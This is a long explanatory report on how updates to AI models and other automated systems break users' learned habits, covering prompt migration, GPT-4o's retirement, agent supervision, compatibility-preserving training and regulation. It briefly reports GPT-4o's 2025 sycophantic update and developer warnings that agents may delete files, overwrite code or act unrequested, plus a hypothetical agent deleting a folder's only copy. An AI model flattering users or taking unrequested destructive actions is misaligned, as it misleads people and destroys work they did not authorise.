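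An old instruction can also start to affect an assistant's behavior when the model changes. OpenAI warns in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in the files it reads while working, such as "skills", which describe how to do a particular kind of task. Unclear or conflicting guidance in these files may make it stop early. If earlier models mostly ignored a line in such a file, the line did no harm and nobody had a reason to delete it. OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files before moving to the new model.

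Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* recommends simplifying the elaborate prompts that developers wrote to make Gemini 2.5 reason step by step, because Gemini 3 may over-analyse them. Many developers also lowered the "temperature", a number that controls how random a model's output is, to get more consistent answers. The guide warns that with Gemini 3, a value below the default of 1.0 may cause the model to repeat itself or do worse on complex mathematics. This setting is easier to overlook than a line in capitals, because a number doesn't show why someone chose it.

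OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends keeping existing prompts and changing only the model name when the prompts are short, explicit and limited to a clear task. It suggests a light rewrite in other cases, such as when "the old prompt was compensating for weaker instruction following". So a prompt that describes the task is more likely to keep working after an update than one that corrects for the old model's weaknesses.

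All three companies benefit when customers move to newer models, and when a new model disappoints, they have an interest in blaming the customer's old prompt. But they see far more prompts than anyone else, and their advice is specific enough for a developer to test in an afternoon. Most of their warnings, however, describe what "may" or "can" happen, with no figures for how often it does.

### Moving a search product to new models

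In *Prompt Migration*, the software company Tursio reports test results from changing the model behind its product, which turns questions in ordinary English into database queries. Tursio built the product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023 and had to replace that model before OpenAI shut it down. With the old prompts, the product passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

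Most of the failures came from misreading what a question implied. When asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 might leave out the command that sorts the results. Both newer models could misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.5-preview also sometimes returned messages such as "could not find", which Tursio's software couldn't process because it expected a formatted list.

Tursio's old prompt for one of these steps contained three short instructions and some examples, and GPT-4-32k inferred the rest. The new prompt specifies the exact format of the answer and what to return when there is nothing to find, and it instructs the model to infer columns that the question only implies. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

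A user had added the emphatic line about tools for the old model. At Tursio, staff had adapted partly by leaving out of their prompts what GPT-4-32k didn't need. A developer who searches old prompts for outdated lines won't find an omission like this. It shows up only when someone runs the new model on realistic questions.

The drop from 100% is hard to interpret, though. Tursio's staff had refined the old prompts until GPT-4-32k passed all the tests, so almost any other model, even an equally good one, would probably have scored lower at first. The recovery to 100% is also hard to interpret, because the staff rewrote the prompts in response to the failed tests. They acknowledge that such tests protect only the existing workload, and they built another set of 110 questions based on what customers had asked.

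A drop of 2 percentage points can also matter for a product that handles thousands of queries a day. If live queries failed at the same rate as the tests, the drop would add 100 failures for every 5,000 queries.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and its new procedure cut that to a couple of weeks. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview. A team without such a procedure could spend most of a three-month notice period adapting to the replacement model.

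Prompts rewritten for one version may have to be rewritten again for a later one. Some of Tursio's prompts grew from a few lines to a page because GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. OpenAI later advised making prompts for GPT-5.5 shorter and leaving more of the method to the model, so a team with page-long prompts would have had to delete much of them to follow that advice.

### GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and retired

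Most people who use a chatbot have no test suite, so when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, users had to find the differences through their own conversations.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days, a figure that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates from the company's records. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model, then withdrew the update because the answers had become too flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy.

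This update was worse for newcomers as well, so its main fault had nothing to do with adaptation. Experienced users may still have been at greater risk. A writer who had learned over several months that GPT-4o was fairly honest about her drafts would have had less reason to doubt its praise than a first-time user. Wu's account doesn't cover whether this happened.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had asked for more time to move important work, such as developing creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

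Wu reports that in late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch users from GPT-4o, or any other model they had picked, to a different one in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. Of all the changes to GPT-4o's availability, this is the closest to an unannounced update, because users could encounter unfamiliar behaviour without having changed anything.

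On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share was probably higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, since *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI had restored it for paying users.

Fifteen days is about as long as Tursio needed with a tested procedure and a technical staff. But GPT-4o's users had known since August that OpenAI wanted to replace it. The company also partly adapted its newer models to these users. It says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer settings for warmth and tone. This resembles the prosthesis experiments in which a decoder adapted to its user's existing behaviour, so the user had less to relearn.

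Developers who had adapted their software to GPT-4o as it behaved in 2025 had no fixed version to keep using. Wu notes that the newest fixed version OpenAI offered them dates from November 2024. They could use later versions only through a label that pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using, and OpenAI removed that label on 17 February 2026.

### Disrupted work and emotional attachment

Users protested against the changes under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described emotional attachment to it.

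Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence (93 of 192) also expressed attachment. Someone who calls GPT-4o a creative partner may have lost both a working method and a companion.

The posts about work most closely match the hazard. Users described learning GPT-4o's quirks, developing ways to prompt it and building their routines around what it produced. One wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Their knowledge of GPT-4o suddenly became much less useful, even if GPT-5 was the better model.

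Many also complained that GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable on complex work. It could have been worse at those tasks, or users' prompts could have been suited to GPT-4o and worked less well with GPT-5. Only a comparison with newcomers could show which explanation is right, and Lai's posts don't allow one. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, quotes one user who found the new model better on some tasks but not on others, so GPT-5 may not have been better or worse overall.

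Emotional attachment can cause distress even when users don't make the kind of mistake that the driver or the doctor makes. When GPT-4o was replaced, one user compared the switch to "meeting a new person", and others wrote that the old model had helped them through depression. These users knew the model had changed and were grieving for it, so retraining them or giving them a list of differences would do little to help.

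The complaint that the newer models were colder may have more to do with adaptation than with empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* measured empathy in the models and concluded that it had not changed. If the newer models were equally empathetic by the paper's measures, people may have been reacting to a different style or to the loss of a familiar way of talking. Someone who had spent a year learning how to get a comforting answer from GPT-4o might get a different answer when using the same words with a newer model. That would be a form of outdated prompt adaptation, though it is only one possible explanation.

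Some of the anger was about having no say. Of the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of lost choice. Lai treats this as suggestive because the group is so small. Still, it makes the volume of protest a poor measure of how much relearning people faced, since the same model might have caused less protest but required just as much relearning if it had first been offered as an option.

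These studies can't show how common any of these problems were. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had used a protest hashtag. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with an AI model, but searched for the same hashtag, so the larger sample has the same bias. Someone who lost an afternoon to the change, rewrote her prompts and carried on had no reason to use that hashtag.

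### How experienced users supervise AI agents

The risks are greater when a model acts on a user's behalf. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as changing a program and running it, and the user decides how closely to watch it. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it continue without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

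The rate at which people intervened nearly doubled but remained low, which fits both Anthropic's emphasis on the increase and The Decoder's description of people as not intervening much more often. The two trends together suggest that many people stop approving every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

This way of supervising depends more on knowing the particular version. A user who approves each command can judge it on its own, but one who interrupts only when she is suspicious has to know what trouble usually looks like, and an update can change that. Like the doctor with her elderly patients, she may then miss the evidence that her expectations are out of date.

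The increase in automatic approval has other possible causes. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, that manual approval is the default, so some users may have been setting the product up as they preferred. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, who would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time of the report. People who used it that heavily may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, so learning may not explain the whole gap between them and beginners.

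A later study by Anthropic reports that people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, which is enough to form habits. But the study covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so it can't be used to follow individuals from an old version to a new one.

Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work give the best clue about whether users' habits persist through an update. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of its turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models could already handle more independence than users gave them.

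We'd also expect a smooth trend if people carried their habits from one model to the next. If users had become cautious with each new model, the longest turns should have shortened after a release. But the figure is a seven-day average, which hides brief changes. If turns were 20% shorter for one day, the average would fall by only about 3%. The figure also describes only one turn in a thousand, pooled across all users, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary user treated a new version in its first week.

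Anthropic could test whether users' habits carry over to a new model by comparing each person's approvals and interruptions before and after the day they switched. If people kept approving automatically at the same rate, their habits had carried over. The new version might deserve the same trust, so Anthropic would also need to know whether users were letting more errors through.

Explaining a model to its users may not make them check its output more carefully. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant and planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. Half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others also learned how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions,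 and their letters contained more errors.

The experiment did not involve an update, and its result may not be stable. In a pilot with eight people, the better-informed group had accepted proportionally fewer faulty suggestions (11%, compared with 22%). The video explained how the assistant worked in general, and a message that names the kinds of error a new version makes might have a different effect.

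### The absence of a documented accident

None of these guides, usage reports and studies describes a safety incident caused by a user's outdated habits. They document instructions that didn't work as intended, failed software tests, disrupted work and distress. They were mostly written to improve prompts or understand a protest, so there was little reason to look for accidents.

The developers' advice shows how an update could create this hazard, because versions differ in what they do without asking. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.6 might delete files, overwrite shared code or post to outside services unless told otherwise. Claude Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification.

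Suppose a programmer works for six months with an agent that always stops before deleting anything. She turns off manual approval and never writes an instruction about deletion, since the agent stops without one. Her employer then switches to a version that follows instructions more closely and makes fewer programming errors, but deletes files it classifies as unused. The new version deletes the only copy of a folder.

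The agent's log would show a deletion that her settings allowed and her instructions did not forbid. An investigator who didn't know that she had chosen those settings for the previous version might reasonably call them careless.

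## Training a new version to avoid new errors

Developers can try to reduce the hazard before release by training a new version to keep what the old one got right. Ordinary training doesn't do this. It adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers in the training data. For a yes-or-no prediction, the usual loss on one case is

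L = −ln p

where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 2.30 at p = 0.1. The old version appears nowhere in this formula. A new error therefore adds no more to the loss than an error the old version also made, and a developer who retrains on more data has no control over where the errors end up.

In the retraining tests described earlier, Bansal and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. For hospital deaths, this is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Retraining raised the area from 0.68 to 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts about each patient, but the compatibility score was only 0.40. A neural network improved more on the same task, from 0.71 to 0.84, and had a compatibility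 score of 0.76.

A better ranking doesn't guarantee more right answers, though. If the old version was right in a share a of cases, a score of 0.40 means that the new one can be right in at most 0.4a + (1 − a), even if it fixes every old error. The new version is therefore right less often than the old one whenever a is above 62.5%. Bansal and colleagues report these results as ranking scores, not accuracies, so in this extreme case the new version may have ranked patients better but made worse yes-or-no predictions.

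### A penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to add a second term to the loss:

new loss = L + λ × D

D equals L if the old version got the case right, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weight λ.

Suppose the doctor's new readmission software assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer for one patient, so L = 0.51. If the old version got this patient wrong, the loss stays at 0.51. If the old version was right and λ = 2, the loss is 0.51 + 2 × 0.51 = 1.53, so the patient counts three times as much in training as they would if the old version had been wrong. With λ = 0, training works as usual.

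The penalty reduces accuracy when the model can't distinguish patients who will return to hospital from those who won't. Suppose ten patients have identical records, and six of them later return. The old version predicted that none would, so it was right about four. Ordinary retraining produces a version that predicts all ten will return, because most did. This corrects six errors and creates four new ones. With λ = 1, the four patients count double and outweigh the six, so the new version keeps the old prediction. It makes no new errors but gets only four of the ten right instead of six. If the new version also had a blood test that separated the two groups, it could get all ten right, and avoiding new errors would not reduce its accuracy.

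In tests on reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, Bansal and colleagues found that raising λ at first increased the compatibility score with little loss of performance. The loss became clear in roughly the second half of the range, when they pushed for high compatibility.

They also tried two penalties that make the new version imitate the old one's probabilities. One applies to every case, so it also pushes the new version to copy old mistakes. The other applies only where the old version was right. Both did worse than the penalty on new errors in all three domains. The old version was trained on only 200 examples, so it might give a right answer a probability of 55% when the larger dataset justifies 95%. Imitation then pulls the new version back towards 55%.

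These tests involved no users. The assembly-line experiment showed that compatible updates help people, but the researchers set the AI's error boundaries themselves, so the experiment did not show that software trained with this penalty helps people.

### Compatibility for one user at a time

Martinez, Gal and colleagues, in *Improving the Performance-Compatibility Tradeoff with Personalized Objective Functions*, adapted the penalty to individual users. They gave each training case the weight

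(1 − λ)(w₀ + w₁u) + λc(w₂ + w₃u)

where u is 1 if the case comes from this user's own history and c is 1 if the old version got it right. Otherwise they are 0. Here λ runs from 0 to 1. If all four w's are 1 and λ is 0.5, a case from the user's history that the old version got right has a weight of 2, and someone else's case that it got wrong has a weight of 0.5. The researchers set each w to 0 or 1, trained models with nine combinations, and chose the one that did best on a part of the user's history they had kept out of training.

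On a measure that combines performance and compatibility, personalised models did up to 90% better on average than the general penalty, and up to 300% better for some users. But they beat the general penalty in only 26%, 16% and 16% of tests on the three datasets. Choosing the best combination with hindsight would have raised these figures to 63%, 30% and 40%, so part of the difficulty is picking the right one from a user's history. The method also assumes that people will keep using the system as they did before.

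A hospital might prefer to train one model per department instead of one per doctor. In an earlier version of the work, Martinez and colleagues found smaller gains for groups than for individuals, possibly because a group's cases are more like everyone else's.

The "users" in the later paper's three datasets were people whose behaviour the software predicted, such as students answering maths questions. They hadn't learned when to trust those predictions. The results therefore show that a model can fit one person's data better, but they don't show that it can preserve what a doctor has learned about her software.

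### From image recognition to language models

Around the same time, Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020) worked on the problem in image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, they called new errors "negative flips", the name most later papers use. Their method, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old one's outputs and gives more weight to images that the old model classified correctly.

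They also found that using a group of several models as the reference reduced new errors further without lowering accuracy. Some new errors come from randomness in a particular training run, and averaging several runs removes part of it. Running several models takes more computation, so *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) averaged the weights of several new models to make a single one. This reduced new errors as much as averaging the models' predictions, with no extra computation in use.

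*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to language models. Developers often adapt a general model to a task, such as summarising conversations, by training a small add-on called an adapter. When the general model changes, they have to train a new adapter, and some answers that used to be right become wrong.

MUSCLE, developed at Apple, trains the new adapter further. At each step, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in the training text. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the new version's if the prediction is right, and towards the old version's if it is wrong.

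In the update from Meta's Llama 1 model to Llama 2, ordinary retraining produced new errors on 10.3% of the questions in a multiple-choice test of language understanding. MUSCLE cut this to 6.1%, which raised the compatibility score from about 86% to 92%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%. Higher accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the drop in new errors, because they fell by 41% while total errors fell by only 24%.

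The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the update from Microsoft's Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, new errors on the same test rose slightly. On school maths, the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 lost 3 percentage points of accuracy and hardly reduced new errors. Phi 1 had answered only 3.4% of those questions correctly, so there were few correct answers to preserve.

Recent methods deal with more specific kinds of update, such as adding new categories to a classifier. This leaves less room between the old categories, so a small shift can turn a confident right answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the old model to protect the old categories and a separately trained model to teach the new ones.

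*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) is about models that learn to decline questions they can't answer. Its method, ReFrain, sets a threshold for declining by checking how many right answers would be lost on separate test images. The underlying model doesn't change, so the only possible new error is a needless refusal. That error is safer for someone like the doctor, because she would notice a missing prediction but not a wrong one.

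Most of these methods require the old model or its outputs. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, note that commercial restrictions often prevent access to old models. A company that rents a model can test a replacement but usually has to leave this kind of training to the developer.

### How many right answers language models lose

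Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of fairly small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the new versions got 25–29% of the questions wrong that the old ones had answered correctly, across five updates. The losses were 10–14% on short programming tasks and 3–24% on school maths. On harder maths problems, one Mistral update got 55% of the previously correct answers wrong, while overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

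Some of these losses would not matter to a user. On another multiple-choice test, the models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old right answers were probably lucky guesses, and nobody could have learned to rely on them. In the multiple-choice tests, new errors were more common where the old model had low confidence. This pattern was weaker in maths and programming, where more of the losses may have been answers that a user had good reason to trust.

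Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one programming test, this fixed 29% of the new errors and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In a maths test, it fixed 27% but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model missed some questions that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a developer might do worse with a new update.

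In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab included commercial models among those they tested. They asked each model to grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and counted a grade as right if it exactly matched a human's. They kept the prompt the same when they changed the model.

Yu and colleagues describe their new-error rates as shares of the old model's correct grades, but the numbers fit only as shares of all grades. For example, they report a 6.7% rate of new errors and a 21.8% rate of corrected errors for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and the difference of about 15 points matches the rise in accuracy. The table therefore gives compatibility scores, calculated from these rates and the accuracy averaged over the two test collections.

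| Update | Accuracy before and after | New errors, share of all grades | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% → 49% | 2.3% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% → 58% | 5.7% | 89% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% → 38% | 6.7% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 59% → 46% | 22.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% → 37% | 28.0% | 52% |

The Qwen and GPT updates made the graders worse overall, so a newcomer using this prompt would have been worse off too. But the prompt reproduces one that other researchers developed on an early GPT model, and part of the drop may be because it no longer suits the model.

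The result more closely resembled the hazard when a different prompt made the model answer a list of questions about each passage. GPT-5 Mini was then more accurate than GPT-4o Mini (48% compared with 45%), but it misgraded about a quarter of the passages that the older model had graded correctly.

Reading a model's reasoning would not always reveal such errors. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to diagnose new errors across the Gemini Flash versions, and checked a sample of 50 themselves. With the list of questions, in 18% of the new errors the model reasoned soundly but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning.

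Small losses can add up when updates are frequent. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash through 3.8 Flash within three and a half months. If each of ten updates kept 95% of the previous version's right answers and no lost answer came back, only about 60% of the first version's right answers would remain.

### What the compatibility score leaves out

The score ignores which answers users check, but a developer could log the answers people accept unchecked and count only those. Suppose that 400 of the doctor's 1,000 patients are elderly, and that she accepts the predictions only for them without checking. The original score is 98% whichever patients the 20 new errors concern. Counting only the predictions she accepts unchecked, the score is 95% (380/400) if the errors concern elderly patients and 100% if they concern younger ones. The logs may miss some checks, though, since a doctor may check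 a prediction on paper before accepting it.

Compensation is harder to deal with because the score falls only when a right answer becomes wrong, so it doesn't measure harm from correcting an error. The update to the lane-keeping aid is globally compatible by Bansal and colleagues' definition, because the old version was never right. No value of λ would have protected the experienced driver, since D is zero wherever the old version was wrong.

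The definition suits the users Bansal and colleagues wrote it for, who either accept an answer or do the task themselves. If an update corrects an error in a case that such a user does by hand, at worst she keeps doing unnecessary work. The definition fails for people who, like the driver, adjust an answer instead of replacing it.

Echterhoff and colleagues partly address this. They argue that users may have developed "coping strategies" for a model's wrong answers, so they also count changes from one wrong answer to another. MUSCLE reduced these changes in the Llama update. But they count a change from wrong to right as purely a gain. To detect the driver's problem, a developer would have to measure the car's position after her usual correction, not just the aid's output.

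New errors are harder to identify in open-ended text, because two different summaries of the same conversation can both be good. Echterhoff and colleagues compare each summary with one written by a person, using a score based on shared words, and count a new error whenever the score falls after an update. By this measure, 49% of summaries got worse in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, even though the average score rose slightly. Many of these drops may be too small for a reader to notice, so the researchers also report the average size of a drop.

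However, developers can't tell from shared words whether a summary has become misleading. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that developers could use an AI model as the judge instead. Yu and colleagues' results show the risk in this, since a newer version of the judge could give a different verdict on the same text.

Preserving old behaviour can also preserve old faults. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that MUSCLE might pass on the old version's biases, though they didn't test whether it does. When the model being trained makes a mistake, the method pulls it towards the old version whether or not the old version was right. They also tried a variant that used the old version only where it was right, but on a test of common sense it cut new errors by 20%, compared with 34% for the standard method.

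Bansal and colleagues' penalty is safer in this respect, because it never rewards a wrong answer directly. It can still preserve a fault, as it did for the six of the ten identical patients whom the old version got wrong. It also favours groups that the old version served well. Suppose the old version was right about 95% of patients in one group and 60% in another. With λ = 2, each patient the old version got right counts three times and every other patient counts once, so the average weight is 2.9 in the first group and 2.2 in the second.

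A developer can correct this imbalance by giving the second group more weight, and can leave out the penalty for behaviour that should change. Both fixes require the developer to know about the fault in advance. Familiar behaviour can also hide a dangerous change, as it did with MCAS.

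## Testing, announcing and phasing in an update

Training a new version to avoid new errors doesn't help users who compensate for a fault that the update removes. Developers also have to find out how those users compensate and help them stop. Some regulators already require parts of this work, most thoroughly in aviation.

### How aviation grades the differences between aircraft

US federal regulations (eCFR) require an airline to train its pilots on the differences between its aircraft of the same type if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds the training necessary. The FAA's advisory circular *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), still listed as active in August 2026, describes how the agency decides how much training a new or modified aircraft requires. The circular is guidance, so manufacturers may propose another method.

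The FAA sorts differences into five levels.

| Level | Kind of difference | Typical minimum training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minor differences that pilots can learn about by themselves | A bulletin or revised manual page |
| B | A changed system or procedure that pilots need help to understand or remember | A lecture, video or computer course |
| C | A change to part of a task that pilots have to practise | A device that simulates the system |
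| D | Changes to whole tasks that pilots have to combine in real time | A device that simulates flying |
| E | Differences so large that pilots need a highly realistic setting | A full flight simulator |

A written notice (Level A) is enough only if the difference is obvious to the pilot and easy to handle, or if it barely changes procedures and "does not adversely affect safety if the information is not reviewed or forgotten". The update to the lane-keeping aid would fail this test, because the driver can't see the change and could drift towards oncoming traffic if she forgot about it.

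Changes to a layout can require much more than a notice. The FAA (2007) reported that differences in the Boeing 767-400's flight deck, such as its displays and switch positions, put it at Level D compared with the 767-200.

To choose a level, the FAA tests pilots who are experienced and current on the old aircraft but untrained on the new one. They fly a check in the old aircraft to establish their normal performance, then another in the new one. In a later test, pilots take the manufacturer's proposed training, pass a check and fly realistic routes while assessors look for errors linked to the differences. If pilots repeatedly fail, the FAA may require a separate type rating, a licence endorsement for that aircraft.

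This process tests learned behaviour directly, because the pilots bring their habits from the old aircraft into the test. It doesn't include a group of newcomers, so it can't always separate errors caused by old habits from errors caused by a difficult aircraft. That matters less to the FAA, since pilots need training in either case.

The FAA may skip these tests and decide by analysis alone if a change doesn't affect how the aircraft handles and pilots need only Level A or B training. Its examples include minor avionics upgrades, but the data-entry errors in Sarter and Woods's survey show that changes that look minor to an engineer can still cause problems.

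The test results also depend on which situations the pilots fly, and an ordinary flight would not have exposed MCAS. After the MAX crashes, US law required the FAA to use evaluation pilots from American and foreign airlines with varying levels of experience, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. The FAA also wants the comparison aircraft to reflect the combined changes over a design's lifetime, which makes it harder to overlook many small changes.

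### Rules for updates to cars

The United Nations' rules on vehicle software concentrate on the update itself. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a carmaker that updates cars remotely must be able to tell users beforehand what the update is for, what changes it will make, if any, to the car's functions, how long it will take and what won't work during installation. Afterwards, users must be able to find out whether the update succeeded, what it changed and whether the manual has changed too.

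The list also includes instructions for carrying out the update safely. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, writes that if installing an update while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the car until the installation finishes. These duties protect the driver during installation, but a carmaker could cover every item on the list without telling experienced drivers which habits to drop afterwards.

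The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that approval authorities enforce R156 mainly by auditing how a manufacturer manages its updates and interviewing the people involved. Since 7 July 2026, the rule has applied in the EU to new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. Revised guidance on R156, which covers the duty to notify users, was on the agenda for a UN session in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

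UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), or R171, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It explicitly addresses one learned behaviour, which is that drivers supervise a system less as they come to trust it. The car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and the manufacturer has to provide free information about what the system can do, its limits and how the car behaves when it reaches them.

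This information describes the current system. The required topics don't include a comparison with the version the driver already knows. UNECE also concedes that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material.

R171's override rule may protect experienced drivers better. A driver must always be able to override the system's steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly enough to lift 5 kg. A driver with an outdated mental model can therefore still take control in the way she knows, a protection that 737 MAX pilots lost with MCAS.

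An April 2026 proposal to amend R171 would let systems omit requests to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads, and would add safety management for cars already in use (GlobalAutoRegs). If regulators adopt it and carmakers update existing cars to match, drivers who treat those requests as their cue to look up will have to learn a different cue.

China's industry ministry and market regulator issued stricter rules for assisted driving in February 2025. Carmakers must test remote updates adequately, file them with the ministry before release, and may not use them to hide defects. These duties mainly concern the software and the manufacturer's conduct, not what drivers have learned.

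### Changes to medical AI that regulators approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI seek approval for some future updates before building them. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without submitting a new application.

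FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that the plan also cover how the maker will inform users and, where appropriate, train them. The plan can therefore address users' learned behaviour, though it mainly concerns the device's own performance. A maker could also include in its plan a test of each update with experienced doctors.

### When nobody can explain what changed

Most of these rules involve telling users about a change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that developers may be unable to explain such a change. He uses "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't say why the new and old versions give different outputs for the same input.

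In his example, a doctor enters the same facts about two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily right. A doctor who works at two hospitals can have the same problem on the same day if each hospital updates its copy of the system with its own data.

Hatherley accepts that human experts also change their minds without explaining why. But a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons, and a single model may influence millions of decisions. He expects update opacity to make disagreements between versions harder to resolve and relearning slower. The effect on relearning is his inference, since Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether an explanation would have sped it up.

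Hatherley considers three remedies designed for this problem. Developers could explain the change by building tools that answer questions such as "Why did this version diagnose pneumonia when the last one diagnosed bronchitis from the same facts?" Existing tools explain only the current version. He warns that the new tools, like existing ones, would probably approximate a model's reasoning, and that they could make doctors overconfident and give them more to read.

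Another remedy, dynamic reporting, would send users an "update card" after each change, listing new accuracy figures and changes in the training data and error boundary. A developer that updates its model every other day couldn't realistically keep this up. Hatherley also objects that such a card describes the model in general and doesn't explain why the model's reasoning changed in a particular case.

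His last remedy is compatible updates. These give up some accuracy, and he points out that developers in some fields also can't measure compatibility reliably. For example, doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it, so they may disagree about which of the old system's answers were right.

Hatherley suggests that, until better remedies exist, simpler models whose reasoning people can follow may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. He argues that these models may be less accurate on their own but still lead to better decisions when people use them.

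His objection to update cards is weaker for the hazard discussed here. The driver only needs to know that her lane-keeping aid has stopped pulling to the right, not why it used to. The doctor with the readmission software could protect her patients by following an instruction on the card to check predictions about elderly people, even if nobody could explain the new errors. An explanation matters more when she has to decide which of two conflicting answers to believe.

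### An invented update to a triage aid

Suppose a hospital's emergency department sees 1,000 patients a week. Software gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100, which a nurse can adjust. Patients with a final score of 60 or more see a doctor immediately.

The old version scores people who take beta blockers 20 points too low, because these drugs slow the heart and can hide a racing pulse. Experienced nurses have learned to add 20 points. The new version corrects this, but it scores some patients with abdominal pain too low, which the old version didn't do.

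For example, a patient on beta blockers should score 50 and can safely wait. The old version shows 30, and the nurse raises it to 50. The new version shows 50, but the nurse raises it to 70 out of habit, and this patient goes ahead of people who need a doctor more. The new version also gives 50 to a patient with abdominal pain who should score 70. The nurse doesn't question the score, because the software used to be reliable for such patients, and the patient waits.

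#### Find out what nurses compensate for

The developer can start by comparing the scores the software displayed with the nurses' final scores. If nurses raise scores by an average of 19 points for patients on beta blockers and 1 point for everyone else, they are almost certainly compensating for something. The developer can then interview the nurses to learn why, and to find any written rule such as "add 20 for beta blockers".

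Interviews alone would miss habits that, as Tsay and colleagues note, people can no longer describe. People may also leave out a workaround they remember, as the captain did after the flight before the Lion Air crash. Human Factors 101's *Technical change*, a guide to managing changes in industry, recommends involving the people affected so that the assessment reflects how they really work. This is practical advice, not an experimental result.

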